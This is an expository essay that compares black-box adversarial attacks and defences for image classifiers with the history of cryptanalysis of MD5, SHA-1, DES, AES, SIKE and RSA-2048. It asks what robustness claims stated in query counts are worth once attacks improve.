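In most cryptography, a solution such as the encryption key exists, but an attacker would take too long to find it. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) showed that the same can be true of a classifier's adversarial examples, at least for a task designed for the purpose.

The construction starts with any classifier that has adversarial examples when only a limited number of input entries can be changed. Each input comes with a digital signature, a short code that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check. The new classifier checks the signature first and gives no answer if it is wrong. An attacker who alters the input therefore needs a new signature to match. The signature is short enough to fit within the allowed change, so an adversarial example exists,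 but finding it requires forging a signature.

To avoid relying on one public key, Garg and colleagues give every input its own key and attach it to the input. An attacker could replace that key with his own, so they encode it with an error-correcting code. Replacing it would then take more changes than the bound allows.

The proof assumes, as most cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A second construction protects a classifier that must always give an answer. Attackers with limited computing power almost never fool it, while those with unlimited power make it wrong about half the time. Garg and colleagues also prove a converse, that any such gap between limited and unlimited attackers implies the existence of the kind of hard computational problems cryptographers need.

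Photographs do not come with signatures, however, and Garg and colleagues leave open whether anything similar is possible for image classification. Later work has extended the theory but not settled the question. *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* (2022) uses signatures to build a task in which a model with no parameters resists computationally limited attackers, but resisting unlimited attackers takes many parameters. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) proves that every learnable classification task has either an attack that fools every sufficiently small defender or a defence that holds against every sufficiently small attacker, but it does not establish which of the two exists for photographs.

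Computational hardness can also work against the defender. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task that has a very robust classifier, but learning that classifier efficiently would require breaking a standard cryptographic assumption. The result doesn't give a lower bound on the number of queries an attacker needs.

### A secret ensemble and a limit on rounds

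*A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, by Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019), describes a defence for ordinary image classes. The defender trains many networks, each to separate two groups of classes. The classes are assigned to the groups at random for each network, and the defender keeps the assignments secret. Each class then has its own pattern of plus and minus answers across the networks. The classifier returns the class whose pattern is closest to the networks' answers, or no class if none is close enough.

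Any two classes differ on about half the networks, so an attacker has to change many answers at once without knowing the groups. Shi and colleagues prove that this is hard if no allowed change flips a randomly chosen network's answer almost every time. Suppose there are 1,000 networks, the classifier tolerates 5% wrong answers, and the attacker's best change fails on 20% of the random assignments. Their proof then limits the chance of a successful attack to 0.7%. If the change fails on only 10%, the limit is 100%, which is no guarantee.

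They tested the assumption on CIFAR-10 with 40 random networks but did not prove it. It held for most pairs of classes, but many pictures violated it when the target was "frog", perhaps because frogs look so unlike the other nine classes that the networks learn to detect them separately.

The proof covers only an attacker who sends all queries in one round, before seeing any answers. Shi and colleagues also tested ten rounds, with the attacker training a surrogate on the answers, and the defence held up. They excluded attacks that choose each query after seeing the previous answer, saying that such attacks took at least 10,000 queries. A year later, RayS needed a median of just over 500 on an undefended network. This does not show that RayS would break the ensemble, but it suggests that an attacker with a small query budget could use a kind of attack that the proof does not cover.

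### Which floors hold, and for which models

| Source | Model | Attacker | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duchi and colleagues | Worst-case convex function of d numbers | Sees pairs of noisy values, must come within a of the minimum | About d/a² steps |
| Kerger | Worst-case convex function of d numbers | Sees exact values, makes no random choices, needs extreme accuracy | About d²/log d queries |
| Głuch and Urbanke | Nearest neighbour on two line segments | Sees labels, needs one rule for all inputs | Proportional to the number of training examples |
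| Głuch and Urbanke | Simplified stand-in for a small network on spheres | Sees labels, needs one rule for all inputs | Proportional to d |
| Garg and colleagues | Classifier that checks signatures | Has limited computing power | Infeasible, if one-way functions exist |
| Shi and colleagues | Ensemble with secret groups | Sends all queries in one round | Infeasible, if an untested number of classes is large enough and the assumption about random changes holds |

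None of these lower limits on queries applies to an ordinary deep network trained on photographs and attacked one picture at a time. For such a network, the only current way to prove that an attack will fail is to show that the picture has no adversarial example within the allowed size of change. Certified defences can prove this, but Garg and colleagues point out that they do so only for changes so small that slightly larger ones, which people still would not notice, can fool the classifier.

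## How cryptanalysis lowered stated key strengths, and how far the comparison holds

Nobody has proved a useful lower bound on the computation needed to break the common ciphers either. Cryptographers still state the ciphers' strengths in bits, and about fifty years of attacks show how well those figures have held up.

### MD5 and SHA-1

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length. Two different files with the same fingerprint are called a collision. Software often signs the fingerprint instead of the file, so an attacker who creates a collision between a harmless file and a harmful one can get the harmless file signed and attach the signature to the harmful one.

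MD5, which Ronald Rivest designed in 1991, produces 128-bit fingerprints. Hashing 2^64 files gives about 2^127 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 2^128 chance of matching. A collision therefore becomes likely at around 2^64 files however good the function is, and MD5's claimed security against collisions was 2^64 operations.

In 1996 Hans Dobbertin found a collision in MD5's inner function, but only from a starting state that MD5 never uses. Eight years later Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues produced real collisions using about 2^39 operations. Their method starts from a chosen difference between two messages and follows it through MD5's 64 steps until it cancels out. The difference stays on the planned path only if certain intermediate bits take particular values. The attacker can force many of these bits by choosing parts of the message. Every bit they leave to chance doubles the number of message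 pairs they have to try, so forcing ten more bits reduces that number by a factor of about a thousand.

Later researchers kept the basic method and found ways to force more bits. *Improved Collision Attack on Hash Function MD5* (Liang and Lai, 2005) describes an attack that took up to five hours on a 1.7 GHz Pentium 4. Four months later, *Fast Collision Attack on MD5* (Stevens, 2006) described one that took an average of about five minutes, or 2^34.1 operations. With favourable starting values, it took about one minute on a 3 GHz Pentium 4. That processor's clock ran less than twice as fast as the earlier one's, so nearly all of the gain came from improvements to the method.

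The *MD5* page from ECRYPT, a European research network, lists an attack by Vlastimil Klima with a complexity of 2^29. *Fast Collision Attack on MD5* (Xie, Liu and Feng, 2013) reduced this to about 2^18 by looking for the message difference with the fewest hard conditions and the most freely adjustable words. An ordinary PC can run that attack in under a second.

The loss of 46 bits applies only to that one task. Xie and colleagues needed 2^41 operations to find two colliding messages that each fit in a single 64-byte block. Finding a file that matches a given fingerprint should take 2^128 operations, and the best published attack, from 2009, still takes 2^123.4.

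SHA-1 produces 160-bit fingerprints, so finding a collision was claimed to take 2^80 operations. Leurent and Peyrin, in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, date its design to 1995 and the first theoretical attack to 2004. That attack needed about 2^69 operations, more than anyone could carry out at the time, and the first collision was found in 2017. Stevens and colleagues report in *First Collision for Full SHA 1* that many companies had been slow to replace SHA-1 because finding a collision had seemed impractical for eleven years.

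In 2020 Leurent and Peyrin reduced the work needed to find a collision from 2^64.7 to 2^61.2 operations, which they estimated would cost about $11,000 in rented graphics cards. They also worked on chosen-prefix collisions, a harder variant in which the attacker has to extend two given beginnings until the fingerprints match. The best attack on this variant before 2019 needed 2^77.1 operations. *From Collisions to Chosen-Prefix Collisions* (Leurent and Peyrin, 2019) reduced this to between 2^66.9 and 2^69.4. A year later they reduced it to 2^63.4 and produced a chosen-prefix collision, using 900 graphics cards for two months at a cost of about $75,000.

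### DES, Triple DES and AES

For ciphers, faster machines sometimes mattered more than better methods. DES, the 1977 US encryption standard, has a 56-bit key, shortened from the 128 bits of the IBM cipher it was based on. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman complained that the National Security Agency's computers would be able to try every key within a day, while the agency estimated that this would take 91 years.

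Cryptanalysts found better methods than trying every key. Linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui published in 1993, uses sums of input, output and key bits whose total is an even number slightly more or slightly less than half the time. With enough messages and their encryptions under the same key, the attacker can work out which key bits would produce that bias. A 2001 analysis estimated the work at 2^39 to 2^43 operations. But the attacker also needs 2^43 known messages of eight bytes each, or about 70 terabytes that the victim has encrypted without changing the key.

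In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke DES by trying keys on a machine it had built for less than $250,000. The machine found the right key in 56 hours. This kind of search takes up to 2^56 operations, thousands of times more than linear cryptanalysis, but it requires only a few bytes of known text.

Triple DES applies DES three times with three keys, totaling 168 bits. An attacker can take one known message, encrypt it under all 2^56 values of the first key, and store the results. The attacker then decrypts the matching ciphertext under all 2^112 combinations of the other two keys and looks for a match among the stored results. This "meet in the middle" attack takes 2^112 operations instead of 2^168. Cryptographers knew about it before Triple DES was standardized and rated the cipher at 112 bits from the start, so the attack did not lower its stated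 strength.

The strength of AES, which replaced DES in 2001, has barely fallen. In 2011, the biclique attack reduced the work needed to recover a 128-bit key from 2^128 to 2^126.1 operations. The attack still tests every key, but it shares part of the calculation between related keys, cutting the work by a factor of less than four. It also needs 2^88 texts processed by the victim under one key.

### SIKE

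SIKE is a way for two computers to agree on a secret key, designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a fourth-round candidate in NIST's competition for such schemes when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack on it at the end of July 2022. The attack recovered the secret key of SIKE's smallest version, which was supposed to be as hard to break as AES-128, in about an hour on one processor core. It used a theorem from 1997 and some extra information that SIKE's users publish in every exchange.

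At three billion cycles a second, an hour is about 2^43 processor cycles. Castryck and Decru broke the largest version of SIKE in less than a day, so a longer key would not have made it secure.

| Scheme and attacker's goal | Claim or key length (bits) | Best attack (bits) | Loss (bits) | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD5, any collision | 64 | 18 | 46 | 1991–2013 |
| MD5, match a given fingerprint | 128 | 123.4 | 4.6 | 1991–2009 |
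| SHA-1, any collision | 80 | 61.2 | 18.8 | 1995–2020 |
| DES, key | 56 | 39 to 43, with 2^43 known messages | 13 to 17 | 1977–2001 |
| Triple DES, key | 168, rated at 112 | 112 | 56, none of it unexpected | – |
| AES-128, key | 128 | 126.1 | 1.9 | 2001–2011 |
| SIKE, smallest version | About 128 | About 43, in processor cycles | About 85 | 2017–2022 |

### Factoring RSA-2048 on a quantum computer

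RSA, a widely used public-key system, is secure only as long as nobody can factor the large number in the public key. Its designers could not set its strength in advance, so cryptographers estimate it from the best known factoring method. By this estimate, a 2048-bit key has 112 bits of strength against ordinary computers. The largest RSA number that has been publicly factored has 862 bits.

A large quantum computer could factor such numbers with an algorithm Peter Shor published in 1994. Since no such machine exists, researchers estimate how big it would have to be. They count physical qubits, which make frequent errors, and logical qubits, which are groups of physical qubits that correct one another's errors. They also count Toffoli gates, the common operation that uses the most resources.

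In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2048-bit RSA integer would take 20 million physical qubits running for eight hours. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, lowered this to under a million qubits running for less than a week, with the same assumptions about the hardware. The main saving came from using fewer logical qubits than researchers had thought necessary. They had widely assumed that factoring an n-bit number required at least n logical qubits, because the intermediate results are n bits long. In 2024 Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher avoided these long intermediate results by calculating remainders modulo many small primes and combining them approximately. Their method needed little more than n/2 logical qubits, but about 2 trillion Toffoli gates, compared with 3 billion in the 2019 estimate. Gidney then cut the method's gate count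 more than a hundredfold.

Most of that 20-fold drop in qubits was a trade for time, which shows when the two are multiplied:

| Estimate | Physical qubits | Run time | Million qubit-days | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 6.7 | Square grid, 0.1% error rate |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | About 5 days | About 5 | Same |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February 2026 | 139,000 | 1 week | 1.0 | 0.1% error rate, denser error-correcting codes |
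| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February 2026 | Under 100,000 | 1 month | About 3 | Same |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 0.07 | Cat qubits, one kind of error assumed absent |

*The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) also estimates that a million qubits would take eight hours. Live Science's *Quantum computers need just 10,000 qubits* reported a March 2026 study of computers that use single atoms as qubits, in which 26,000 qubits could break RSA-2048 in as little as seven months. That is about 5.5 million qubit-days, no better than Gidney's figure, so the number of qubits needed can fall steeply without reducing the total work.

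Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, lowered the total work by about five orders of magnitude compared with the first estimates fifteen years earlier. They credit algorithms, hardware design and error correction together. But their main estimate assumes that a cat qubit, a superconducting circuit that naturally resists one of the two main kinds of error, goes about 100 years without an error of that kind. The longest time that the company behind the study has measured is 44 minutes, according to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*. If the time is about an hour, Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that the algorithm would need 45,000 qubits.

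Two papers from November 2026 reduced the gate count. Sharma and Lau (2026), in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, look up table entries for several primes at once. Their best circuit uses 1,806 logical qubits and 2.55 billion Toffoli gates, 61% fewer gates than the circuit Gidney published. Gidney's design also needs fewer gates when it uses more qubits, so Sharma and Lau searched 534,240 settings of it for the lowest gate count at each number of qubits. Compared with those settings, the reduction was 46%. Without the shared lookups, their other changes reduced the count by only 1% to 3%. Query counts need the same kind of correction when the older attack was badly tuned.

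In *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues used large language models to search for better circuits and reached 0.98 billion gates with 2,433 logical qubits. Their largest reduction came from sharing lookups across up to 24 primes, an improvement that another group found at about the same time.

The estimates have fallen faster than the Oxford physicist Peter Leek expected. Rambler's *Взлом шифрования с помощью квантового компьютера оказался в 20 раз проще*, a Russian news report from May 2025, quotes him on Gidney's paper, which he thought was probably the last big gain in the efficiency of Shor's algorithm. He expected better error correction to cut the number of qubits by a further factor of four or five, but within nine months the Pinnacle estimate cut it by a factor of about ten.

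### How cryptographers plan for losses

Both AES-128 and MD5 are broken in the usual sense of the word, so Aumasson proposed finer terms. He calls a scheme "broken" if an attack takes at most 2^80 operations, "wounded" if it takes between 2^80 and about 2^100, "attacked" if it takes far more than 2^100 but fewer than the claimed number, and "analyzed" if no attack takes fewer than claimed. On this scale, collision attacks make MD5 and SHA-1 broken, while AES-128 is only attacked.

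Cryptanalysts also give early warning by attacking versions of a cipher or hash function with some rounds removed and reporting how many rounds they can break. By 2013 they could find collisions in SHA-256 cut from 64 rounds to 31. For SHA-3 they had reached 6 of 24 rounds by 2017. Users can follow this progress and switch while several rounds are still unbroken. Aumasson thinks that designers have used more rounds than necessary, and that SHA-3 would be safe with 10.

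Standards bodies also set dates for retiring key sizes. In 2005 NIST set 2010 as the end date for 80-bit strength, equivalent to 1024-bit RSA keys, and since 2015 it has disallowed anything below 112 bits for key agreement. Quantum computers are prompting the next dates. Jacobs's *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected* reports that NIST recommends phasing out vulnerable systems after 2030. Computer Weekly's *Noisy quantum hardware could crack RSA-2048 in seven days* reports that regulators are pressing banks to replace RSA-2048 by 2035.

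In 2001 Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul turned such planning into a formula. They started from the judgement that DES's 56 bits were adequate for commercial use in 1982. They then assumed that computing power per dollar would double every 18 months, which takes away two thirds of a bit a year, and that attackers' budgets would double every ten years, which takes away another tenth. For ciphers they assumed no progress in attack methods. The key length needed in year y is then

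56 + (2/3 + 1/10) · (y − 1982)

This gives 78 bits for 2010 and 90 for 2026, and reaches the 128 bits of AES only in about 2076. For factoring, they added another two thirds of a bit a year because they expected factoring methods to keep improving at their past rate.

Forecasts of this kind can be too cautious. In 2003, RSA Security expected 1024-bit keys to become crackable between 2006 and 2010, but nobody has publicly cracked one. Forecasts can also miss a sudden jump. Michael Murphy, deputy chief technology officer of a company that sells quantum-safe encryption, told Computer Weekly that advances in quantum computing would come in large, unpredictable steps. His company benefits from that view, but SIKE's history supports it. An allowance of about a bit a year would not have covered SIKE's loss of 85 bits in a month. The usual protection is to combine an old scheme with a new one, so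 that an attacker has to break both. Pappalardo and colleagues recommend such hybrids for the move away from RSA.

### Query counts in bits

Query counts can go on the same scale by taking the base-two logarithm.

| Attack | Task | Queries | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO, 2017 | Untargeted, scores | 384,000 (cap) | 18.6 |
| NES, 2018 | Targeted, label only | 2.7 million (median) | 21.4 |
| Square Attack, 2019 | Untargeted, scores | 197 (mean) | 7.6 |
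| RayS, 2020 | Untargeted, label only | Just over 500 (median) | 9.0 |
| GFCS, 2022 | Untargeted, scores and a surrogate | 6 (median, VGG-16) | 2.6 |
| BASES, 2022 | Targeted, scores and 20 surrogates | 1.8 (mean) | 0.8 |

The number of queries fell by 11 bits from ZOO to Square Attack and by 16 bits from ZOO to GFCS, but much of that comes from changes of task. Queries for untargeted l2 attacks without surrogates fell by a factor of about 250, or 8 bits, and queries on the standard l-infinity task fell by 3 to 4 bits from NES to Square Attack. These losses are smaller than SHA-1's 19 bits and far smaller than MD5's 46. The estimated total work for factoring RSA-2048 fell by about 17 bits, though over fifteen years.

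The number of queries needed fell by 11 bits in a little over two years, or nearly 5 bits a year. Lenstra and Verheul allow for a loss of less than one bit a year in ciphers. Their method of projecting a steady rate forward fails here, because the remaining 7.6 bits would have been gone by mid-2021, leaving one query, the fewest an attacker can send.

The greater difference is in where the two declines started. MD5 fell from 64 bits to 18, while query counts started at about 18 bits. The units differ, since a query runs a whole network and an MD5 operation is tiny. One run of Inception-v3 takes roughly 2^32 multiplications, so ZOO's cap of 384,000 queries comes to about 2^51 multiplications and Square Attack's average of 197 to about 2^40. Changing the unit shifts the start and the end by the same number of bits, so the loss is unchanged. Even in multiplications, ZOO's 2017 total was far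 below Aumasson's limit of 2^80 for a break. At Clarifai's old price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries, ZOO's cap would have cost about $920 and Square Attack's average less than 50 cents.

The 64-bit strength stated for MD5 was the collision resistance that an ideal hash function with MD5's output size could offer, and cryptanalysts then showed that MD5 fell short of it. An early attack on Inception-v3 needed 384,000 queries, or about 18.6 bits. Nobody designed the model to withstand that many queries, so the figure only reflects how inefficient the attack was.

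Faster computers don't lower a query count, so nothing here corresponds to the way DES was defeated. The entire decline in queries came from better search and from preparation on the attacker's own machine. MD5 is therefore the closest precedent for the kind of decline, though not for its size.

### What the two histories share

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from 1880s cryptography that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. They therefore want a defence to be evaluated against attackers who know how it works and adapt to it. Shi and colleagues went further and called their ensemble with secret class groups a cryptographic approach.

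Researchers in both fields publish attacks that test other people's designs. NIST chose AES after a competition in which rival teams attacked one another's ciphers for three years. Madry and colleagues posted their adversarially trained MNIST network as an open challenge, which produced the 88.13% white-box figure that Square Attack nearly matched.

In both fields, improvements build on earlier ones. Stevens, Klima and Xie and colleagues all used Wang's idea of steering a difference through MD5. AutoZOOM combined elements of ZOO and NES, and Square Attack combined elements of the parsimonious attack and SimBA. In each field, one early breakthrough also brought a large part of the gain. Wang's attack took 25 bits off MD5's strength at once, and the step from ZOO to AutoZOOM took about 7 bits off the query count.

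Neither field can prove that attacks will stop improving. In *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters*, Judson and Feigenbaum (2022) warn that "a stroke of inspiration" could refute an unproved assumption that a deployed encryption scheme depends on. The paper is about how lawyers and policymakers should read such caveats and does not discuss adversarial examples, but the warning applies to them too.

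In both fields, the work an attack takes also depends on the attacker's exact goal, so a single figure for MD5 or for a classifier is incomplete. Finding an MD5 collision takes 2^18 operations if the attacker can choose both messages freely, and 2^39 if the messages must start with two given prefixes. On Inception-v3, Square Attack averages 197 queries to cause any error and 4,584 to cause a chosen one. That is a difference of 4.5 bits, compared with 21 bits for MD5.

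### Where the comparison breaks down

Adding one bit to a cipher's key doubles the work of trying every key and adds almost no work to encryption. A quantum computer could search the keys in about the square root of the usual time, but doubling the key length restores the old strength. The owner of an image classifier can remove many adversarial examples by training on them, but no known parameter doubles the number of queries an attacker needs with each one-step increase.

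RSA will be in a similar position if large quantum computers are built. Shor's algorithm needs only moderately more work to break a longer key, so cryptographers do not expect any practical key size to protect RSA and are replacing it. Owners of image classifiers have no replacement with a comparable record of resisting attack.

A network's weights are a poor equivalent of a cipher's key, although the black-box attacker lacks them. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret as part of a defence only if the defender can replace it easily and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. A key meets both conditions, but weights do badly on both, because a retrained network often misclassifies the same adversarial examples and every answer reveals something about the weights. An approximate copy of the network is also useful to the attacker, whereas a DES key with one wrong bit decrypts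 a message to nonsense. A surrogate whose gradient has a cosine similarity of only 0.02 with the target's can save the attacker 50 queries a step.

An attacker on MD5 or SHA-1 does the computation on his own machine, where the defender can't limit it. A black-box adversarial attacker must send queries to the defender, who can charge for them, delay them or refuse them. The closest equivalent in cryptography is the amount of data an attack needs, such as the 70 terabytes for linear cryptanalysis of DES. Cryptographers count this data separately from computation, and they also limit how much is encrypted under one key. Ciphers with 64-bit blocks, including Triple DES, begin to leak information after about 2^32 blocks under one key, or 34 gigabytes. In 2017 NIST limited Triple DES to 2^20 blocks per key. Capping queries is therefore a respectable defence, but no such cap is available against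 a 2^18 attack on a hash function.

A limit of 100 queries per picture would stop many runs of Square Attack, but no practical limit would stop BASES, which needs only about two queries against an undefended network.

A successful cryptographic attack often exposes many messages, because an attacker who finds a key can read everything the victim encrypted with it. An adversarial example is a single altered picture, and the attacker needs more queries to alter the next one. At an average of 197 queries per picture, altering 10,000 pictures takes about 2 million queries, or 21 bits. The larger total helps only a defender worried about mass attacks, since altering one picture still takes 197 queries on average.

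The contrast weakens when attackers prepare in advance. The Logjam attack of 2015 did one large calculation for each 512-bit prime that web servers used to agree on keys, after which breaking an individual connection took little computation. Pappalardo and colleagues note that 8.4% of the top million domains accepted such short primes, and that two primes covered 92% of those domains. A set of surrogate models works in much the same way, requiring a lot of work up front and little for each picture. Cryptographers have rules for counting work shared across targets. For example, the standard method breaks 100 elliptic-curve keys with about ten times the work of breaking one. Papers on black-box attacks mostly report only the work per picture.

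A classifier has an advantage that ciphers and hash functions lack, because a picture may have no adversarial example within the bound, and then no number of queries will find one. This is probably true of most of the 88% of pictures that withstood both Square Attack and white-box attacks on the adversarially trained MNIST network. A cipher always has a key, so trying every key must eventually succeed, and a hash function must have collisions because there are more possible files than hash values.

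The white-box attack is the strongest objection to treating queries as bits of security. Cryptographers publish the whole design of AES and still expect an attacker to need 2^126 operations, whereas an attacker with an undefended network's weights can usually fool it in seconds without any queries. The query count therefore measures how much querying it takes to make up for not having the weights, and it falls to zero if they leak or the owner publishes them. Similar reasoning appears in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, which does not count extra attack time as extra robustness. Carlini is an author of both that paper and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, and the two positions are compatible, because the field can assume a well-informed attacker, as cryptography does, without measuring security in bits.

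## What a robustness claim in queries is worth after attacks improve

Suppose the owner of a ResNet-50 classifier allows 100 queries per picture because Bandits, a leading score-based attack from 2018, usually needs more. In tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues, the median successful Bandits attack on this network took 136 queries, so the limit would have stopped more than half of the attacks. With the later Square Attack, the median was 11. Within about 17 months, the same limit on the same network went from stopping most attacks to stopping a minority.

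*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) shows the same effect across six attacks. It reports how many CIFAR-10 pictures an undefended WideResNet-28 network still classified correctly after 100 and after 2,500 queries per picture, with an epsilon of 8 grey levels. Without any attack, the network's accuracy was 94.8%.

| Attack | Accuracy after 100 queries | Accuracy after 2,500 queries |
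|---|---|---|
| NES | 83.4% | 12.2% |
| Bandits | 69.9% | 41.0% |
| SimBA | 53.0% | 4.0% |
| SignHunter | 41.1% | 0.04% |
| Square Attack | 39.4% | 0.09% |
| QueryNet | 13.5% | 0.03% |

With a limit of 100 queries, this network kept 83% accuracy against NES, 39% against Square Attack and 13.5% against QueryNet, which trains three surrogate models to imitate the target. At its original 50 queries per step, NES would have taken only two steps within that limit. An owner who had tested the network only with NES could have claimed that it kept 83% accuracy against an attacker with 100 queries.

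### Prices and daily limits

A service can also rely on the cost of queries. The table applies Clarifai's 2018 price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries to the query counts from earlier sections, and adds a hypothetical limit of 1,000 queries a day.

| Attack | Goal and access | Queries per picture | Cost | Days at 1,000 queries a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO, 2017 | Untargeted, scores | 384,000 (cap) | $922 | 384 |
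| NES, 2018 | Targeted, scores | 11,550 (median) | $28 | 12 |
| NES, 2018 | Targeted, label only | 2.7 million (median) | $6,480 | 2,700 |
| Square Attack, 2019 | Targeted, scores | 4,584 (mean) | $11 | 5 |
| Square Attack, 2019 | Untargeted, scores | 197 (mean) | $0.47 | 0.2 |
| RayS, 2020 | Untargeted, label only | Just over 500 (median) | $1.20 | 0.5 |

The attacks had different tasks, but the costs do show how much less protection the service's price offered by 2019.

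Raising the price of every query is a poor remedy. To make the average Square Attack cost as much as ZOO's cap, the service would have to charge about $4.68 per query. An honest customer classifying 1,000 photographs would then pay $4,680 instead of $2.40. The service could charge more for only some queries, and researchers have begun to study attackers who face unequal prices. But the owner would have to know which queries to charge more for, and a single query from an attacker looks much like anyone else's.

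A daily limit has a similar weakness, because it applies to an account and an attacker may have several. A limit per picture is even harder to enforce, because the attacker changes the picture with each query. The service has to recognise 100 slightly different pictures as versions of one.

### Defences tested at a fixed budget

Other defences don't limit the number of queries but make each answer less useful. Researchers usually test them with a fixed budget of n queries per image, a set-up that *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) formalises. The reported success rate therefore applies only to the attack and the value of n tested. A defence can do well on this test by making adversarial examples rarer or harder to find, and the defences below mostly make them harder to find.

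A service can defend itself by adding a little random noise to every picture before classifying it. Score-based attacks compare the scores of two similar pictures, and the noise changes both scores unpredictably. If a helpful change lowers the margin by 0.002 and the noise moves it by about 0.01 either way, the attacker can hardly tell a helpful change from a harmful one. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) states that the defender must keep the noise small enough that the classifier's predictions hardly change.

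Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, tested eight query attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and concluded that a small amount of noise could neutralise most of them with almost no loss of accuracy. *Random Logit Scaling* reports less favourable results from later tests on a ResNet-50, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures, an epsilon of 0.05 and 10,000 queries. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 cut the success rate of Bandits from 99.6% to 53.2%, but that of Square Attack only from 100% to 85.9% and that of NES from 99.3% to 97.0%. Square Attack makes large changes, whose effects are easier to detect despite the noise. NES probably lost little because it already averages over many random directions.

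An attacker can also send the same picture repeatedly and average the answers. Averaging 100 answers shrinks independent noise by a factor of ten, from 0.01 to 0.001 in the example above, so the attacker can detect the helpful change again using 100 times as many queries. The noise has added between 6 and 7 bits, as measured in the previous section, and this gain depends on how much noise honest users will tolerate.

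*Random Logit Scaling* tests averaging on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. Over 1,000 steps, Square Attack succeeded on 56.8% of pictures with one query per step and on 82.7% when it averaged ten. Without averaging, it succeeded on 89.8% with the same total of 10,000 queries. The extra queries broke the defence here, but averaging was not an especially good way to use them.

Stronger noise protects better but lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. *Closing the Gap* (Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues, 2023) examined this trade-off for label-only attacks on CIFAR-10. Its main test attack was PopSkipJump, a version of HopSkipJump adapted to classifiers with random answers. Noise of 0.07 raised accuracy under this attack by almost 13%, but cut accuracy on ordinary pictures by almost 30%. Preserving ordinary accuracy required noise below 0.02, while bringing accuracy under attack above 70% required at least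 0.05.

Zimmer and colleagues add noise only when the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold. A label-only attacker searches along the decision boundary, where two classes are tied as most likely, so neither can have a probability above one half. Most ordinary pictures get a much higher confidence and receive no noise, so the only ones that suffer are those the classifier already found difficult. Zimmer and colleagues report that accuracy under PopSkipJump improved by up to 9% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on CIFAR-100, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by at most 2%. Against SurFree the improvement was up to 34%, with almost no loss on ordinary pictures.

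The same idea should work less well when the service returns confidence scores, because an attacker can use them to tell where the noise begins. Zimmer and colleagues therefore present it mainly as a defence against label-only attacks.

The defence by Chen and colleagues, called AAA, changes the scores, without adding randomness, so that an attacker's progress looks like failure. It works on logits, the raw class scores that a network computes before converting them to probabilities. It divides the possible margins into intervals, each 6 wide in their tests, and reports each margin reversed around the middle of its interval. As the true margin falls from 5 to 1, the reported margin rises from 1 to 5.

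Suppose the attacker lowers the true margin from 6.1 to 5.9. The defence reports 6.1, which is in the interval from 6 to 12, as 11.9, and reports 5.9, which is in the next interval down, as 0.1. The attacker keeps this apparently large improvement and thinks he is about to succeed. Every further step in the right direction now raises the reported margin, so he rejects it. Honest users get the same labels as before because the sign of the margin never changes, and the defence also adjusts the confidence to match the network's real accuracy more closely.

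With altered scores, the WideResNet-28 from the first table kept 80.6% accuracy after 2,500 queries of Square Attack, compared with 0.09% with no defence, 49.2% with random noise and 67.4% with adversarial training. Adversarial training also cut accuracy on ordinary pictures from 94.8% to 87.0%, while altered scores left it unchanged. QueryNet was more effective than Square Attack against altered scores, reducing accuracy to 49.6%.

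Chen and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the defence. Moving in the opposite direction cut accuracy under a 100-query attack from 81.4% to 57.3%. They therefore designed a smoother version based on a sine curve, which kept accuracy at 76.4% under the same attack. They argued that a real attacker would struggle to work out the defence, because he does not know what the service does to its scores. That argument conflicts with Kerckhoffs's principle, because it relies on hiding the method itself rather than a replaceable secret.

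Four years later, *Random Logit Scaling* tested the sine version against a harder attack, the pendulum attack, which is a modified Square Attack. When several steps in a row bring no improvement, the attacker begins keeping changes that make the reported margin worse, then switches back after the next run of failures. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with an epsilon of 0.05, this change raised the success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%. The successful attacks took 2,946 queries on average. The original check against informed attackers had stopped at 100 queries, too few for such an attack to work.

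Altering the scores still gave some protection. Square Attack broke the undefended ResNet-18 on every picture with an average of 115 queries. Against altered scores, successful attacks took about 26 times as many queries, and the attack failed on nearly a fifth of the pictures within 10,000 queries.

*Random Logit Scaling* proposes a defence that multiplies all the logits by a random positive number, m, drawn afresh for each query. This never changes which class comes first, so accuracy stays the same, but it changes the probabilities a great deal. With two classes and logits of 2 and 1, the gap between their probabilities is 0.46 when m is 1, 0.24 when m is 0.5, and almost 1 when m is 10. If a useless change to the input happens to draw a small m, the gap shrinks and the change looks like a large improvement to the attacker, who then has trouble finding anything that beats it.

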